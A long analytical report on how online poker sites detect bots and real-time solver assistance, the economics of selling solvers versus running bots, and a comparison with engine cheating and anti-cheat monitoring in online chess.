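A poker client can look for forbidden software on a player's computer. According to RedStar Poker, the iPoker network monitors running processes while its client is open. The simplest scan compares program names with a list, so it misses renamed programs. GeoComply's *Poker Integrity*, a marketing page, gives the example of a solver disguised as a calculator. The company says its own product looks beyond program names for code inserted into the poker client and for virtual machines, which the leaked bot farm used to keep its identities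 separate.

Much of this software also has legitimate uses. ACR Poker points out that people use remote-access programs for work meetings and IT support, so finding one doesn't prove that anybody cheated. A scan covers only one computer. Fedor Kruse's former roommates alleged that he ran his solvers on a second machine, which the poker client could not have scanned.

More thorough scans intrude further on players' privacy. Course slides from the University of Arizona describe Warden, an anti-bot program in the online game World of Warcraft. It ran every 15 seconds, read the title of every open window and inspected the memory of other programs. A programmer who monitored Warden saw it send email addresses and the addresses of open web pages back to the game company's server, and considered it spyware.

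### GGPoker's software ban

GGPoker tightened its controls after attackers used compromised poker software to see players' cards and may have stolen millions of dollars (Washenko, 2026, *Hacker may have stolen millions in a malware attack*). Its ban of 15 October 2026 covers ten named programs, including the trackers PokerTracker 4 and Hand2Note and the general automation tool AutoHotkey, as well as any similar software. Players may still arrange their tables with ordinary window managers such as PowerToys, according to Miller.

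GGPoker's client will no longer run while a banned program is open, which mainly affects people who keep a tracker running for other sites, according to USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026). GGPoker said that from 23 October it would gradually improve its built-in tools for playing several tables, to replace functions these players had lost.

Patrickson noted that the original announcement included no scale of penalties or appeals process. GGPoker later said that players who ignored the automatic warnings, due to begin on 1 December, could face a temporary suspension or a permanent ban. As of 5 December, there appeared to be no public report of how many players had received warnings or lost their accounts.

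GGPoker also introduced optional security features. Screen Guard hides the tables and the player's cards from screenshots, recordings and remote-viewing programs. Connection Monitor alerts the player to programs with suspicious connections, and DNS Check looks for signs that someone has tampered with how the player's network finds websites.

Making Screen Guard optional is reasonable if the aim is to protect players from spies, but an optional tool does little against bots, because someone whose bot reads the screen has no reason to switch it on. A compulsory version would obstruct bots that work as WinHoldEm did, and screen sharing like that RealOA used to get advice from Ren Lin. It would also inconvenience honest players. ACR warns that its own version, ScreenShield, can interfere with streaming and with recording sessions to review with a coach. ACR's network turns ScreenShield on for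 players who ask, and plans to apply it more widely when scans find software that could give someone else access to the screen.

### What outside analysts could lose

Deadspin objected that the ban would leave few people outside the operators able to examine the data. Outsiders have found serious cheating at GGPoker before. In 2023 a member of the Two Plus Two forum pointed out the abnormal win rate of an account called Moneytaker69. According to Card Player's *Online Poker Site GGPoker Outlines Superuser Breach*, GGPoker then confirmed that the player had exploited its client to estimate his chances of winning a hand.

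GGPoker does not seem to have answered the objection directly. It could reasonably reply that it already forbade outside displays at its tables, and that programs running beside the client had just given attackers a way in. If players could still analyse their hands after closing the client, the ban itself would do outsiders little harm.

But GGPoker also told developers to remove all compatibility with its network if they wanted their programs taken off its warning list. A tracker that complied could no longer read GGPoker hands, even between sessions. Developers would have a good commercial reason to comply, because customers could then keep the tracker open for other sites while playing on GGPoker. This condition could reduce outside scrutiny much more than the ban on using trackers during play.

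### Timing, mouse movements and puzzles

Operators also have records that players lack, such as when each action arrived and, because a poker client can record it, how the mouse moved. A bot may click the same spot every time or take as long over an obvious fold as over a difficult call. Bot builders know that timing can reveal a bot, so human-like timing is weak evidence that a person is playing.

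With real-time assistance (RTA), a person still does the clicking, so mouse movements are of little use for detecting it. Timing may still help. Kevin Ruscitti's accusers, for example, pointed to his long pauses. But people also pause over hard decisions, so operators need other evidence to interpret a delay.

Operators can also interrupt a long session with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program. According to the University of Arizona slides, an honest player might not respond because they are busy at several tables or want opponents to think they are a bot. CAPTCHAs are also a weak defence against a bot farm with an employee on duty who can answer them.

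### Comparing decisions with solver output

Operators can look for RTA by measuring how often a player chooses a solver's preferred action. Easy decisions don't help, since almost everyone gets them right.

Suppose a strong professional picks the preferred action in 80% of difficult decisions alone and 95% with help. Over 100 such decisions, the unaided rate typically varies by four percentage points through luck, so 95% would stand out. But if the professional gets help with only one difficult decision in four, the rate rises to just under 84%. The operator would then need about 1,600 such decisions to see the difference as clearly, and an honest player who had studied harder might also reach 84%.

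Players have used hand histories to show that bots are easier to identify by their decisions when many accounts run the same program. An operator can also train a classifier, a program that learns from examples which combinations of features separate bots from people. Reliable examples are hard to find. A classifier trained on accounts the operator has already banned learns to find similar bots, and undetected bots may be labelled as honest players in the training data. Researchers have built classifiers to find cheats in video games, but they have tested most of them on small or simulated datasets, so their accuracy on a busy commercial site is uncertain.

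### GTO Wizard's fair-play check

Records of solver use can provide more direct evidence than playing style. GTO Wizard AI, released in mid-2023, lets users enter their own stack sizes and possible hands, according to Card Player. GTO Wizard logs these requests, which makes its public Fair Play Check possible.

Honest players often look up a hand after finishing it, so a request that arrives ten minutes after a difficult call looks like study, but one that arrives 15 seconds before the call is suspicious. Operators have exact times for every action, so they can tell these cases apart better than rival players can.

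A narrow time window also reduces coincidences. In a hypothetical example where users look up 10,000 situations an hour, spread evenly across 350,000 possible ones, the chance that someone else looks up a given situation is about 3% within the same hour but only 0.1% within the same two minutes. Real users look up common situations far more often than rare ones, so a match on a common situation is much weaker evidence.

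Tournament final tables suit this method because the exact stacks and prizes rarely repeat. GTO Wizard has released a solver for decisions made before the shared cards are dealt, which accounts for a tournament's own prizes. Fair Play Check includes this solver's solutions and when it generated them. ACR already cross-checks some hands with GTO Wizard and aims to cover every final table, but said in October 2026 that it had not yet done so.

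The method covers only solutions requested from GTO Wizard. The company has no record of a player running a solver on their own computer or consulting a chart they saved weeks earlier, so a clean result doesn't prove that the player didn't use RTA.

### Decisions that are right too often

GGPoker's new win-rate check looks for players who seem to know hidden cards. It checks each hand to see whether the player's decisions were correct against the cards the opponent actually held, and identifies players who are right far more often than any honest style of play would allow.

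The bluffing game between Ann and Bob shows why this can work. At equilibrium, one in three of Ann's bets is a bluff. In hindsight, Bob is right if he calls a bluff or folds to a strong hand. He is right half the time if he calls half the time, and two-thirds of the time if he always folds, which is the best he can do without knowing something about Ann's cards. A superuser can be right every time. Even if Bob always folds, the chance that he is right 30 times in a row is about one in 190,000.

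The same example shows why this check is a poor way to find bots or RTA. Even the best possible program is wrong at least a third of the time against Ann, because it can't see her cards. GGPoker has separate checks for bots and RTA. The company says the new method identified past superuser cases, which is encouraging, but it also needs to know how many honest players the method would flag.

Outsiders can now use a similar tool. In October 2026 AceGuardian, which sells anti-cheating services to operators, released open-source code for detecting superusers from the hands they play, according to PokerNews' *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public* (2026). PokerNews' *The Fight Against Poker Cheaters* identifies AceGuardian's head of game integrity as John Andress, the former professional who previously headed security at A5 Labs.

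Publishing the code lets other people examine the test for mistakes, which they can't do with GGPoker's internal check, but it also lets cheats read it. A player's own hand histories contain some of the necessary evidence, because the player always knows their own cards and can see whether an opponent kept making the right decision against them. But the tool needs those histories, so it will be less useful on sites that make them hard to collect.

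### Changing the games

Operators can also design their games to reduce what bots earn. If a site limits everyone to four tables, the bot account in the worked example plays 75,000 hands a month instead of 112,500 and makes $3,750 instead of $5,625. Its owner can make up the loss with more accounts, but each one needs another identity. The limit also reduces the income of honest professionals who play many tables.

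Anonymous tables hide players' names, so a bot's owner cannot build a record of who plays badly. Other players also cannot connect suspicious hands to one account, so only the operator can search for bots. Restrictions on heads-up displays (HUDs) similarly limit the information available to both bot owners and players looking for bots, though players can still keep records of their own hands if the site provides those records.

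Controlling who sits where may matter more. In October 2025 the site CoinPoker permanently banned several accounts for seat scripting, according to Card Player (2025). Seat-scripting programs collect lobby data to find inexperienced or losing players, then take seats at their tables faster than a person could. Mazur's PokerShark used the same idea.

In the invented $0.50/$1 game described earlier, a skilled player profits at a table with two weak opponents but loses money at a table with only one. An operator that assigned seats at random could move many bots from profitable tables to unprofitable ones without identifying any of them. This would also make the game worse for professionals who choose their tables carefully, and those players pay a lot of rake.

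### Honest players among the flagged accounts

A test that is right about most accounts can still flag many honest players, because bots are usually a small minority. Suppose 1% of a site's 100,000 accounts are bots, and the test catches 90% of them, or 900. If it also wrongly flags 1% of honest players, that adds 990 accounts, more than half of all those flagged. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of honest players, that adds 99.

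| Bots among 100,000 accounts | Error rate on honest players | Bots flagged | Honest players flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If an operator removes most of its bots, the same test becomes less reliable because a larger share of the accounts it flags belong to honest people. An operator that kept banning accounts at the old rate would ban more and more innocent customers.

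GeoComply advertises a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even if that is accurate, an operator needs to know whether the rate is per scan or per customer. If a weekly test wrongly flagged a new random 0.1% of the 99,000 honest players in the first example each time, it would flag about 5,000 of them at least once in a year. If it wrongly flagged the same players every week, the total would stay close to 99.

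A second test can clear many of the honest players wrongly flagged by the first. If it also catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of honest players, and the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, 810 bots and about 10 honest players fail both. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because a professional who studies solver output and plays long hours at many tables may look suspicious on several tests.

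For these reasons, an operator should treat a flag as grounds for an investigation, not a ban. MPN's figures suggest it did so, since it locked the accounts of only about one in six players it investigated. But investigations take time, and a bot can keep playing or its owner can withdraw money until the operator freezes the account.

### Whether bots have become rarer

Operators have published very few good before-and-after figures that would show whether these measures work. QuintAce, a coaching company that partners with AceGuardian, rates bot activity at GGPoker as high in 2021–23 and "near-zero" since 2024. It reports new suspicious groups at ACR in February 2026, after ACR had expanded its data science team and banned virtual machines.

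QuintAce describes these ratings as qualitative and gives no counts to support them. Both QuintAce and AceGuardian sell their products to operators, so they benefit when people believe that bots are a serious problem that a determined site can solve. The decline at GGPoker may be real, but this is weak evidence for it. Even a well-measured decline at one site could mean that bots had moved to another.

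A more convincing study would apply the same test to samples of hands played before and after a new measure, at several sites, and check how many honest players it flagged. The filters an analyst used on QQPK could show whether copies of those bots returned after the bans, but they would not detect bots running a different program. A study would therefore need several independent methods.

Operators' incentives help explain why such studies are scarce. In the worked example, a site that charges the average rake and returns half of it keeps about $5,300 a month from the account. The site loses that income if it bans the bot and nobody takes the seat, but loses nothing if another person takes it and pays as much rake. Busy sites can therefore afford to remove bots more easily than small sites, where one empty seat may end the game.

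However, a ban leaves more money with recreational players, who may also stay longer if they trust the games. GeoComply tells operators in its marketing that players are quitting because they distrust the games rather than because of bad luck. That is a sales pitch, but a site that becomes known for bots could lose far more than the rake from the accounts it ignored.

Regulators can strengthen these incentives. AGCO's *Collusion and Cheating*, part of Ontario's standards, requires operators to have ways to deter and detect cheats, log their detection work, and investigate players' complaints. Operators must also give players a simple way to report suspected bots. But an operator could have all these procedures and still miss most of the bots on its site.

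## Selling solvers and training tools instead of playing

The owner of a strong poker program can avoid all of these checks by selling it to players as a study tool. Several owners have done so, perhaps because they expected to earn more by selling it than by playing with it.

### From PioSolver to subscriptions

PioSolver, which went on sale in 2015, made solvers an ordinary part of professional study. It runs on the user's computer and solves two-player situations from the first three shared cards onwards. MonkerSolver later covered Omaha and hands with more than two players, though it needs a lot of memory and time.

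GTO Wizard instead solved common situations in advance and sold subscribers access to the answers. PokerNews' *GTO Wizard Celebrates 6th Birthday With Free Elite Access for All* (2026) dates the product to 2020. Pitt and Robinson's *GTO Wizard Review 2026* puts its library at more than 10 million solutions. The review also gives it five stars but links to a discount offer, so the praise is weak evidence of the product's quality.

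In 2023 the company added GTO Wizard AI, which solves situations that users set up themselves. AiToolGo's *Revolutionizing Poker Training with GTO Wizard AI* describes it as the result of a partnership with a company called Ruse AI. The partnership's terms do not appear to be public, nor do GTO Wizard's revenue, subscriber numbers or funding. There is no clear public record of a tool maker buying a poker AI start-up.

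The first version of GTO Wizard's solver handled only two players. In September 2026 the company released a solver for the first betting round of tournaments with up to nine players. Getting a new answer after changing one stack size used to take about half an hour, but most situations now take a second, according to *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026). The new solver comes with the company's Ultra subscription.

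Cheaper products compete for the same customers. Ramiro (2026), in *Poker Tools*, collected prices from the sellers' own pages in November 2026, and Card Player and Pitt give the prices of the two subscription solvers:

| Product | What it does | Published price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PokerTracker 4 | Tracker and HUD | $64.99 or $99.99 | Ramiro |
| Hand2Note | Tracker and HUD | $15.99 or $39 a month, billed yearly | Ramiro |
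| DriveHUD | Tracker, HUD and solver | $59.99 to $199.99 for the first year | Ramiro |
| GTO Strategy | Solver and training | Free, $39 or $79 a month | Card Player |
| GTO Wizard Ultra | Solver and training | $359 a month, or $289 on an annual plan | Pitt |

GTO Strategy launched in June 2026. A promotional Bitcoinist article presents it as a tool that people with no solver background can use straight away, so its maker apparently hopes to sell it not just to professionals.

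### How many subscribers equal a bot

The bot account in the worked example makes $5,625 a month at $0.50/$1. An Ultra subscriber on the annual plan pays $289 a month, and 5,625 ÷ 289 is about 19.5, so 20 subscribers bring in slightly more than one bot account:

| Bot accounts | Monthly profit | Ultra subscribers at $289 | GTO Strategy subscribers at $39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,625 | 20 | 145 |
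| 10 | $56,250 | 195 | 1,443 |
| 100 | $562,500 | 1,947 | 14,424 |

Both businesses have costs that the table leaves out. A seller pays for staff, computing and advertising, and often gives discounts. Ultra cost $229 a month on the annual plan for people who signed up by 15 October, and in November GTO Wizard offered everyone a free week of its Elite subscription. If a seller kept half of the $289, it would need 390 subscribers to match ten bots. The bots' owner has to buy identities and replace balances that sites seize.

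The worked example also makes favorable assumptions about the bot's earnings. If each account in the bot farm whose data leaked in 2020 played one session every working day, it earned about $1,300 a month, including rakeback, which is less than five Ultra subscribers pay combined.

Few people will pay $289 a month to study poker, but a seller would need only about 195 subscribers to take in as much as the ten bots. That is equal to about 3.2% of the most active 1% of accounts on a single site in the 2009–10 records, a group of about 6,100.

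For these customers the price can make sense. Someone who plays 36,000 hands a month at $0.50/$1 recovers the $289 subscription by improving their win rate by 0.8 bb/100. At $5/$10 an improvement of 0.08 bb/100 is enough, which is too small for the player ever to measure. At $0.05/$0.10 it would take 8 bb/100, so a player there would have to treat the subscription as a hobby expense, as an amateur golfer treats lessons, but the seller can still earn money from them without having to beat them at poker.

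A bot owner who goes from 100 bots to 200 needs another 600 seats at tables with weak players, while a seller who goes from 1,000 subscribers to 2,000 needs more computing but no seats. Each new subscriber slightly reduces the tool's advantage for the others, because more of their opponents now have it. But players without the tool also fall further behind, so demand may keep rising even as each customer benefits less.

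### What operators can take from a seller

| | Bot accounts | Solver subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | About $1,300 to $5,625 an account | $39 to $359 a paying customer |
| Standing | Against the rules of the large sites, and banned by decree in France | Lawful to sell for study, though sites restrict when customers may use it |
| What a site can seize | The balance in the account | The customer's balance, not the seller's income |
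| Limit on growth | Seats with weak opponents | Customers, and rivals' prices |

Operators name the sellers' products in their rules. According to Ramiro, partypoker lists GTO Wizard and PioSolver among the programs players may not run alongside its client. PokerStars' September 2026 guide goes further and forbids any solver output while the PokerStars software is open, even if the player hasn't joined a table. GGPoker players who use RTA risk a permanent ban and the confiscation of their funds.

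All of those penalties fall on the customer. A subscriber who consults GTO Wizard during a hand may lose their entire poker balance, but GTO Wizard keeps the subscription fee. The company has partly made up for this by helping GGPoker and ACR Poker look for cheats, which also gives operators a reason to tolerate the company.

Selling still carries some risk from operators, however. GGPoker's October 2026 ban covered PokerTracker 4 and Hand2Note, which are both sold openly. A customer who plays only at GGPoker now has less reason to pay $39 a month for Hand2Note. But the developer keeps what that customer has already paid, while a bot's owner can suddenly lose an account balance.

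### What the makers of Libratus and Pluribus did

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm did not release Pluribus or sell it to poker players. They wrote that because poker is played commercially, "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the ..." Brown, who worked at Facebook, told Business Insider that the possible effect on the poker community was part of the reason, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying the program "could be very dangerous for the poker community."

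The Decoder's *Why Facebook's poker AI is a big step for artificial intelligence* describes a similar fear at Facebook that players would use its poker AI to empty online casinos. The wording is slightly odd, because a poker bot wins money from the other players, not the operator.

These statements suggest that people who understood the program well expected it to work in real games. They don't show how much its owner would have won. Business Insider reported that Facebook was also worried about trust, and players could leave a site because they feared superhuman bots, even if those bots earned very little.

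Both researchers also owned part of two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, according to the paper's disclosure. These companies held an exclusive licence to earlier game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory, which made up most of Pluribus. *Let's Read*, a forum commentary on the paper, notes that much of that code came from Libratus and related programs. Publishing it would have given away something the companies had licensed, and the licence may not have allowed it. The paper's only stated reason for withholding the code is the danger to poker, which is believable but probably wasn't the only consideration.

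Sandholm wanted to use the methods outside poker. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, he said that beating five opponents opened up new ways to solve "a wide variety of real-world problems". The paper mentions that researchers had already applied equilibrium ideas to auctions, cybersecurity and pricing. The US Army's research office helped fund the project.

None of this is good evidence that playing would have paid badly. A few million dollars a year in poker winnings would have made little difference to Facebook, and a scandal would have cost it far more. A professor with two companies and a reputation in the field also had better prospects than running a bot farm.

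Keeping the code private probably delayed imitators who lacked expertise, but not for long. Others had the published pseudocode and needed little computing power, and Brown thought similar software could run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse. By 2022 GTO Wizard had its own superhuman program. Students now work with the same basic method. In *Seven Deuce*, a University of Virginia thesis, Xiao investigated ways to improve a two-player program based on counterfactual regret minimisation. Li and colleagues ran all their tests of poker-playing language models for a little over $2,500.

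### Does selling pay better than playing?

The arithmetic seems to favor selling, and Shanky's co-founder said he earned more from selling his bot than he could by using it. But because private users hide their programs, the public mostly sees the ones advertised for sale, and might conclude that nobody could make money by playing even if most owners of strong programs were doing so. BF Corp used its program privately for years before selling it, and outsiders know the details mainly because its founders decided to talk.

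The owner of a strong poker program can also sell it while playing with it. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot in 2022 and went on sale in mid-2023, so someone had a superhuman program for months before customers did. There is no sign that anyone used it to play for money. If the company did so now, it would risk losing the cooperation of operators and the trust of subscribers, who would be paying to train against the program and then losing money to it. A less prominent seller would have less to lose, and could sell an older version while playing with a better one.

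A founder might reasonably choose $300,000 a year from a lawful company selling poker tools over $500,000 from bots. Founders can put the company on a CV, borrow against it or eventually sell it, and they don't have to spend their days disguising accounts. Their decision to sell tools therefore doesn't show that selling them earns more than running bots.

Selling also changes how much there is to win. In the invented six-seat game at $0.50/$1, two weak players each lose 29 bb/100 before rake, which leaves each of the four skilled players with 5 bb/100 after rake. Suppose the weak players study and cut their losses to 22 bb/100. The skilled players now share 44 big blinds instead of 58, or 11 each, and rake still takes 9.5:

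| Each weak player's loss before rake (bb/100) | Each skilled player after rake (bb/100) | Bot's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 5.0 | $5,625 |
| 22 | 1.5 | about $1,690 |
| 19 | 0 | $0 |

The weak players still lose heavily, but when their losses fall by a quarter, the bot's profit falls by 70% because the rake stays the same. An owner who keeps a program private therefore depends on every other owner doing the same. Once one of them starts selling, the rest have less to gain from playing and more reason to sell. Sellers' current earnings are weak evidence of how much someone could have won while they were the only owner of such a program.

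### Whether study has made opponents harder to beat

Most people in the industry think training software has changed how poker is played. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024), a summary of Kit Chellel's Bloomberg feature, reports that even the best players train with software and now concentrate on giving little away. "Machines have taught us to play better, more boring poker," Chellel wrote. Ferraro (2026), in *GTO Strategy Goes Live*, says that study has gone mainstream and that the gap between serious and recreational players is widening. That article promotes a training tool, which readers are more likely to buy if they believe they are falling behind.

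Study has spread unevenly. PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026), written by GTO Wizard's staff, says that the term is now in everyday use but that many players who use it couldn't define it. If mainly the regulars have improved, a bot faces tougher competition for the weak players' money, and the weak players lose it faster and may quit sooner.

The tools no longer teach only equilibrium play. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes nodelocking, which lets a user build a mistake into an opponent's strategy and solve for the best reply. In the bluffing game between Ann and Bob, Ann could lock Bob into calling 80% of the time, and her best reply would then be never to bluff. Users can also create profiles of weak opponents and practise against them. This kind of study would work especially well against a bot that makes the same mistake on forty accounts.

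The overall effect is difficult to measure. The best public data on players' win rates come from 2009–10, before solvers went on sale, and no one appears to have repeated the study with recent hands. Even a repeat could mislead, because if the weakest fifth of players quit, the average opponent would be harder to beat even if nobody had improved. A better test would follow the same players over several years and compare those who started studying with solvers to similar players who didn't. Operators have the hand records for this, and GTO Wizard knows who its subscribers are, but neither has published such a comparison.

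## Engine cheating in online chess as a comparison

Chess players have faced cheap superhuman programs, called engines, for much longer than poker players have. In 2006 the engine Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Anyone can now download Stockfish, a free engine that plays far better than any person. Chess sites also publish more about cheating than poker sites do, so chess gives some idea of what happens to an online game once everyone can get superhuman advice.

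### How engine use shows up in the moves

Someone who cheats at online chess usually runs an engine in another window or on a second device and copies its moves. An analyst checks for this by running an engine on the finished games and counting how often the player chose the engine's top move. The analyst can also measure how much worse the other moves were. If the engine's evaluation puts a player 0.40 pawns ahead after the best move but only 0.10 ahead after the move they chose, the player lost 0.30 pawns, or 30 centipawns, on that move. The average over many moves is the player's average centipawn loss.

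Strong players do well on both measures without cheating, so an analyst has to know what to expect at the player's rating. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, designed a widely used method for this. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives the expected rates of agreement with Stockfish. A strong club player, rated 2100, picks the engine's top move about 50% of the time, compared with 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800, the level of the world's best. The range is narrow partly because many positions have one obvious move.

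Regan expresses a suspicious result as a z-score:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation

For the 2100-rated player, matching the engine is like getting heads when tossing a coin, and the standard deviation over 100 moves is about 5. Suppose this player starts matching 62% of the time, as often as the best players in the world:

| Moves | Expected matches | Actual matches | Standard deviation | z | Chance of doing this well honestly |
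|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 62 | 5 | 2.4 | about 1 in 120 |
| 400 | 200 | 248 | 10 | 4.8 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

At 30 such moves a game, the second row corresponds to only 13 or 14 games. Regan treats a z-score of 2.5 as the minimum for supporting other evidence, and wants about 5 before anyone judges a player on statistics alone. The threshold is so high because players produce nearly 100,000 results a year in events that award prizes under FIDE, the international chess federation, so a few honest players will have results that occur only once in 30,000 times. The same z-score is stronger evidence online than in person because cheating is more common online. Regan puts the share of cheats at up to one in 50 online, and between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 in person.

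A player may also match the engine often because their games happened to contain many forced moves. Regan's full test allows for this by estimating how likely a player of that strength is to choose each move in each position. His slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* give the basic formula as

*p*ᵢ = *p*₁ × e^(−(*δ*ᵢ/*s*)^*c*)

where *p*₁ is the probability of the best move, *δ*ᵢ is how much worse move *i* is, and *s* and *c* describe the player's skill. Take an invented player with *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, and a position with three moves to consider. If the second-best move is 0.1 pawns worse than the best and the third is 0.4 worse, the player finds the best move 67% of the time. If both alternatives are four pawns worse, the player finds it more than 99% of the time, so a match there is no reason for suspicion.

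Occasional help is much harder to detect. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) models a 40-game match in which a cheat consults an engine only in the hardest positions, with 40 of the cheat's decisions analysed in each game. The monitor had essentially no chance of detecting a cheat who got help on five moves a game. It detected 15% of those who got help on eight moves, 79% of those who got help on 12, and all of those who got help on 20. A grandmaster may need help with only one or two moves to win a game, so the most skilled cheats are probably the least likely to appear in any site's figures.

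Timing can add evidence that the moves don't contain. People usually recapture a piece at once and think longer over a difficult choice, but someone copying an engine may spend ten seconds on each. Chess.com, the largest chess site, combines more than 100 gameplay factors with information about behaviour and accounts, according to its guide *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. Chess.com keeps the details secret so that cheats can't use them.

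### How many accounts Chess.com closes

Chess.com publishes its closures for fair-play violations, most of which involve engines, in *The Board Report* (2026), and in monthly posts such as *Fair Play Update* (2025), *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026) and *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). Titled players are those who hold an official title, such as grandmaster:

| Period | Accounts closed | Titled players among them | Source |
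|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | about 314,000 | 34 | *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* |
| November 2025 | 126,000 | 16 | *Fair Play Update* |
| January–March 2026 | 412,200 | 40 | *The Board Report* |
| May 2026 | 163,856 | 20 | *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* |
| June 2026 | 148,623 | 18 | *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* |

Chess.com closed 31% more accounts in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025, while the number of games rose by 14.5%. In January 2026 the site closed the accounts of 0.52% of its active users, according to *Fair Play Update* (2026), compared with about 0.3% a month in mid-2025. Either more people were cheating or Chess.com had become better at catching them, and the counts alone don't show which.

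TarjeiJS reports in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that nearly 40% of the accounts closed for cheating were at most two weeks old, and that half had played no more than 52 games. Software closes about 85% of the accounts without human review. For titled players, a panel of analysts must unanimously agree to the closure, according to *Titled Review Process Explained*.

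Chess.com granted only about 56 of roughly 28,000 appeals (0.2%) in early 2025. This low rate is weak evidence that it rarely bans honest players, because the company decides the appeals itself and most people whose accounts it closes don't appeal.

Chess.com refunds rating points to players who lost them to cheats. In June 2026 it refunded 46.1 million points, about 310 for each closed account. A cheat can't withdraw rating points before a ban, so Chess.com can restore what honest players lost. A poker operator often can't do this once a bot's owner has cashed out.

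### Prize money and cameras

Chess.com does not appear to publish how much prize money cheats have won or forfeited. Most prizes are small by poker standards. An early edition of Titled Tuesday, the site's regular tournament for titled players, paid its three winners $450 each, according to *3 Tie For 1st After Standings Adjusted In Titled Tuesday 10*. A player would need more than 12 such prizes a month to match the $5,625 from the bot account in the worked example. Larger events include a $1 million championship for 64 players in 2022 and the 2025 Comet Open, which had a prize fund of $200,000 according to a forum post by Itz_DarkEmperor in *Exciting Chess.com Updates*.

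To estimate how many people cheat in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's researchers simulated each player's games thousands of times, using ratings to set the chances of a win, draw or loss. They then counted the players who scored above the range containing about 95% of their simulated results. In one event in July 2023, eight of 438 players did so, about three more than luck alone would produce. Those extra players imply a cheating rate of 0.68%, although luck produced eight or more in 17% of the simulations. The estimate was below 2% in 99% of events over more than three years, according to *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday* (2024).

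This method could miss someone who cheats every week, because their online rating would rise until their results looked normal. Regan's *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions* largely avoids that problem because it uses in-person ratings and formulas fitted to in-person games from 2019. He reached a similar conclusion with different data, so the low estimate is fairly credible, at least for cheating heavy enough to change results.

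In September 2025, Chess.com began requiring monitoring software called Proctor in most prize events. It films players from two angles, monitors the room's audio, and shows staff the player's screen and running programs. More than 400 people play under these conditions in each Titled Tuesday, according to *Fair Play Update* (2025).

Chess.com reports that closures in prize events then fell by half. *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* reports that results suggesting outside help also nearly vanished. This is better evidence that engine use fell, because cheats who had only learned to hide devices from the cameras would still have had suspicious results, but it comes from the company that built the software. Seven of the closures came from the Comet Open and Bullet Brawl, which didn't use Proctor.

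Monitoring also causes problems for honest players. In March 2026 the grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani complained that they had received no points for rounds they missed in a prize event. *State of Chess* reports that Chess.com changed the rule so that players who disconnect can rejoin in the next round.

Most titled players caught in November 2025 had cheated in ordinary games with no prize. Some confessions published by Chess.com help explain why. One titled player described getting obsessed with beating strong opponents, and another was "sure others were using it too". Chess.com chose which confessions to publish, but, like the figures, they indicate that people cheat at chess for rating and status even when there is no money to win.

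### The Niemann affair

Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at a tournament in St. Louis in September 2022. Carlsen withdrew, which many people took as an accusation of cheating. The next day Chess.com closed Niemann's account and removed him from its $1 million championship. According to Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022), Niemann then admitted cheating online at 12 and 16, but said he had never cheated in person, or in a prize event after the age of 12.

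A month later, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games between 2015 and 2020, including prize events and games he played at 17. Doggers (2022), in *Chess.com*, reported that Regan agreed about these games and that the company had found no clear evidence of cheating in person. According to Time, Regan had separately examined Niemann's recent in-person play and found it within the normal range for his rating.

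Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura for $100 million that October. A judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled in August while Niemann was appealing, according to Rediff's *Carlsen and Niemann settle dispute over cheating claims* (2023) and 404 Media's *Chess Cheating Saga Ends*. Chess.com let Niemann return but stood by its report. *Chess.com Concludes Legal Dispute With Hans Niemann, Niemann To Return To Chess.com* quotes Carlsen's acknowledgment that there was "no determinative evidence" of cheating in their game. But he still maintained in a 2026 Netflix documentary that Niemann had cheated, according to Prosnitz's *Untold* (2026).

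Niemann's admissions and the online evidence concern different games from the win against Carlsen that started the dispute. Statistics could support a finding about a hundred online games, but that one game contained far too few moves to show whether he cheated. Niemann has since played in person for years under close scrutiny, and in May 2026 he ranked 12th in the world. That makes it more plausible that he could have beaten Carlsen honestly, though it doesn't prove that he did.

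### When accusations do harm

Kramnik, who lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, later became the best-known accuser of cheating in online chess. In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026) reports that the case concerned his public statements about several players, including David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. FIDE (2026) listed charges that included making "reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations" of cheating.

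Naroditsky, a popular American teacher and streamer, denied the allegations before he died in 2025, aged 29. Brown (2026), in *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating*, calls the accusations unproven and reports that Kramnik plans to appeal.

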